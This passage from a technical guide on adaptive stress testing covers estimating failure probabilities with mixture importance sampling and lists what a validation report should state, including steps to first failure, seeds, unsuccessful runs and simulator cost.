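The bracketed term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Corso and colleagues note that q must be able to produce every disturbance sequence that leads to a failure. A trained AST policy is a poor choice for q because it concentrates on one kind of failure. If it almost never samples the others, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise. If a tenth of the rollouts are drawn from the original model and q is calculated for the mixture, every weight stays at or below 10 and the other failures have some chance of being sampled.

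*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the total probability of failure first, since the same search also finds individual failures and the most likely of them. An engineer who needs a failure rate for certification should plan to use such a method from the start.

### What to report

A reader needs the definition of E, the probability model, the starting states and the software version to interpret any result. The following details make the search itself possible to judge:

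- *Steps to first failure*, for each run. Rollouts vary in length, especially with the backward algorithm, so simulator steps are a fairer unit than rollouts. If seven of ten runs succeed after about 100,000 steps and three find nothing in a million, an average of 100,000 hides the three.
- *Best likelihood against steps*, with one curve per run, so that readers can see whether the search was still improving. The likelihood should be undiscounted and exclude the distance term, and the report should state whether it is a log-density or a stand-in such as −M.
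- *The number of random seeds* and the spread between them. Lee and colleagues plot standard errors over 100 encounters, which mix differences between encounters with the luck of each search. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises against standard errors because they amount to confidence intervals with a low level of confidence.
- *Runs without a failure*, with their budgets. In their 2021 study, Koren and colleagues mention several cases in which a loaded policy found nothing, but they don't give the number of attempts.
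- *The heuristic and its weights*, including α, β, the unit of distance and any versions that the engineer tried and abandoned.
- *Cost in every simulator*, in steps and in hours. The 4,060 detailed steps of the DriveSim search, for example, followed 265,450 in the simple simulator.
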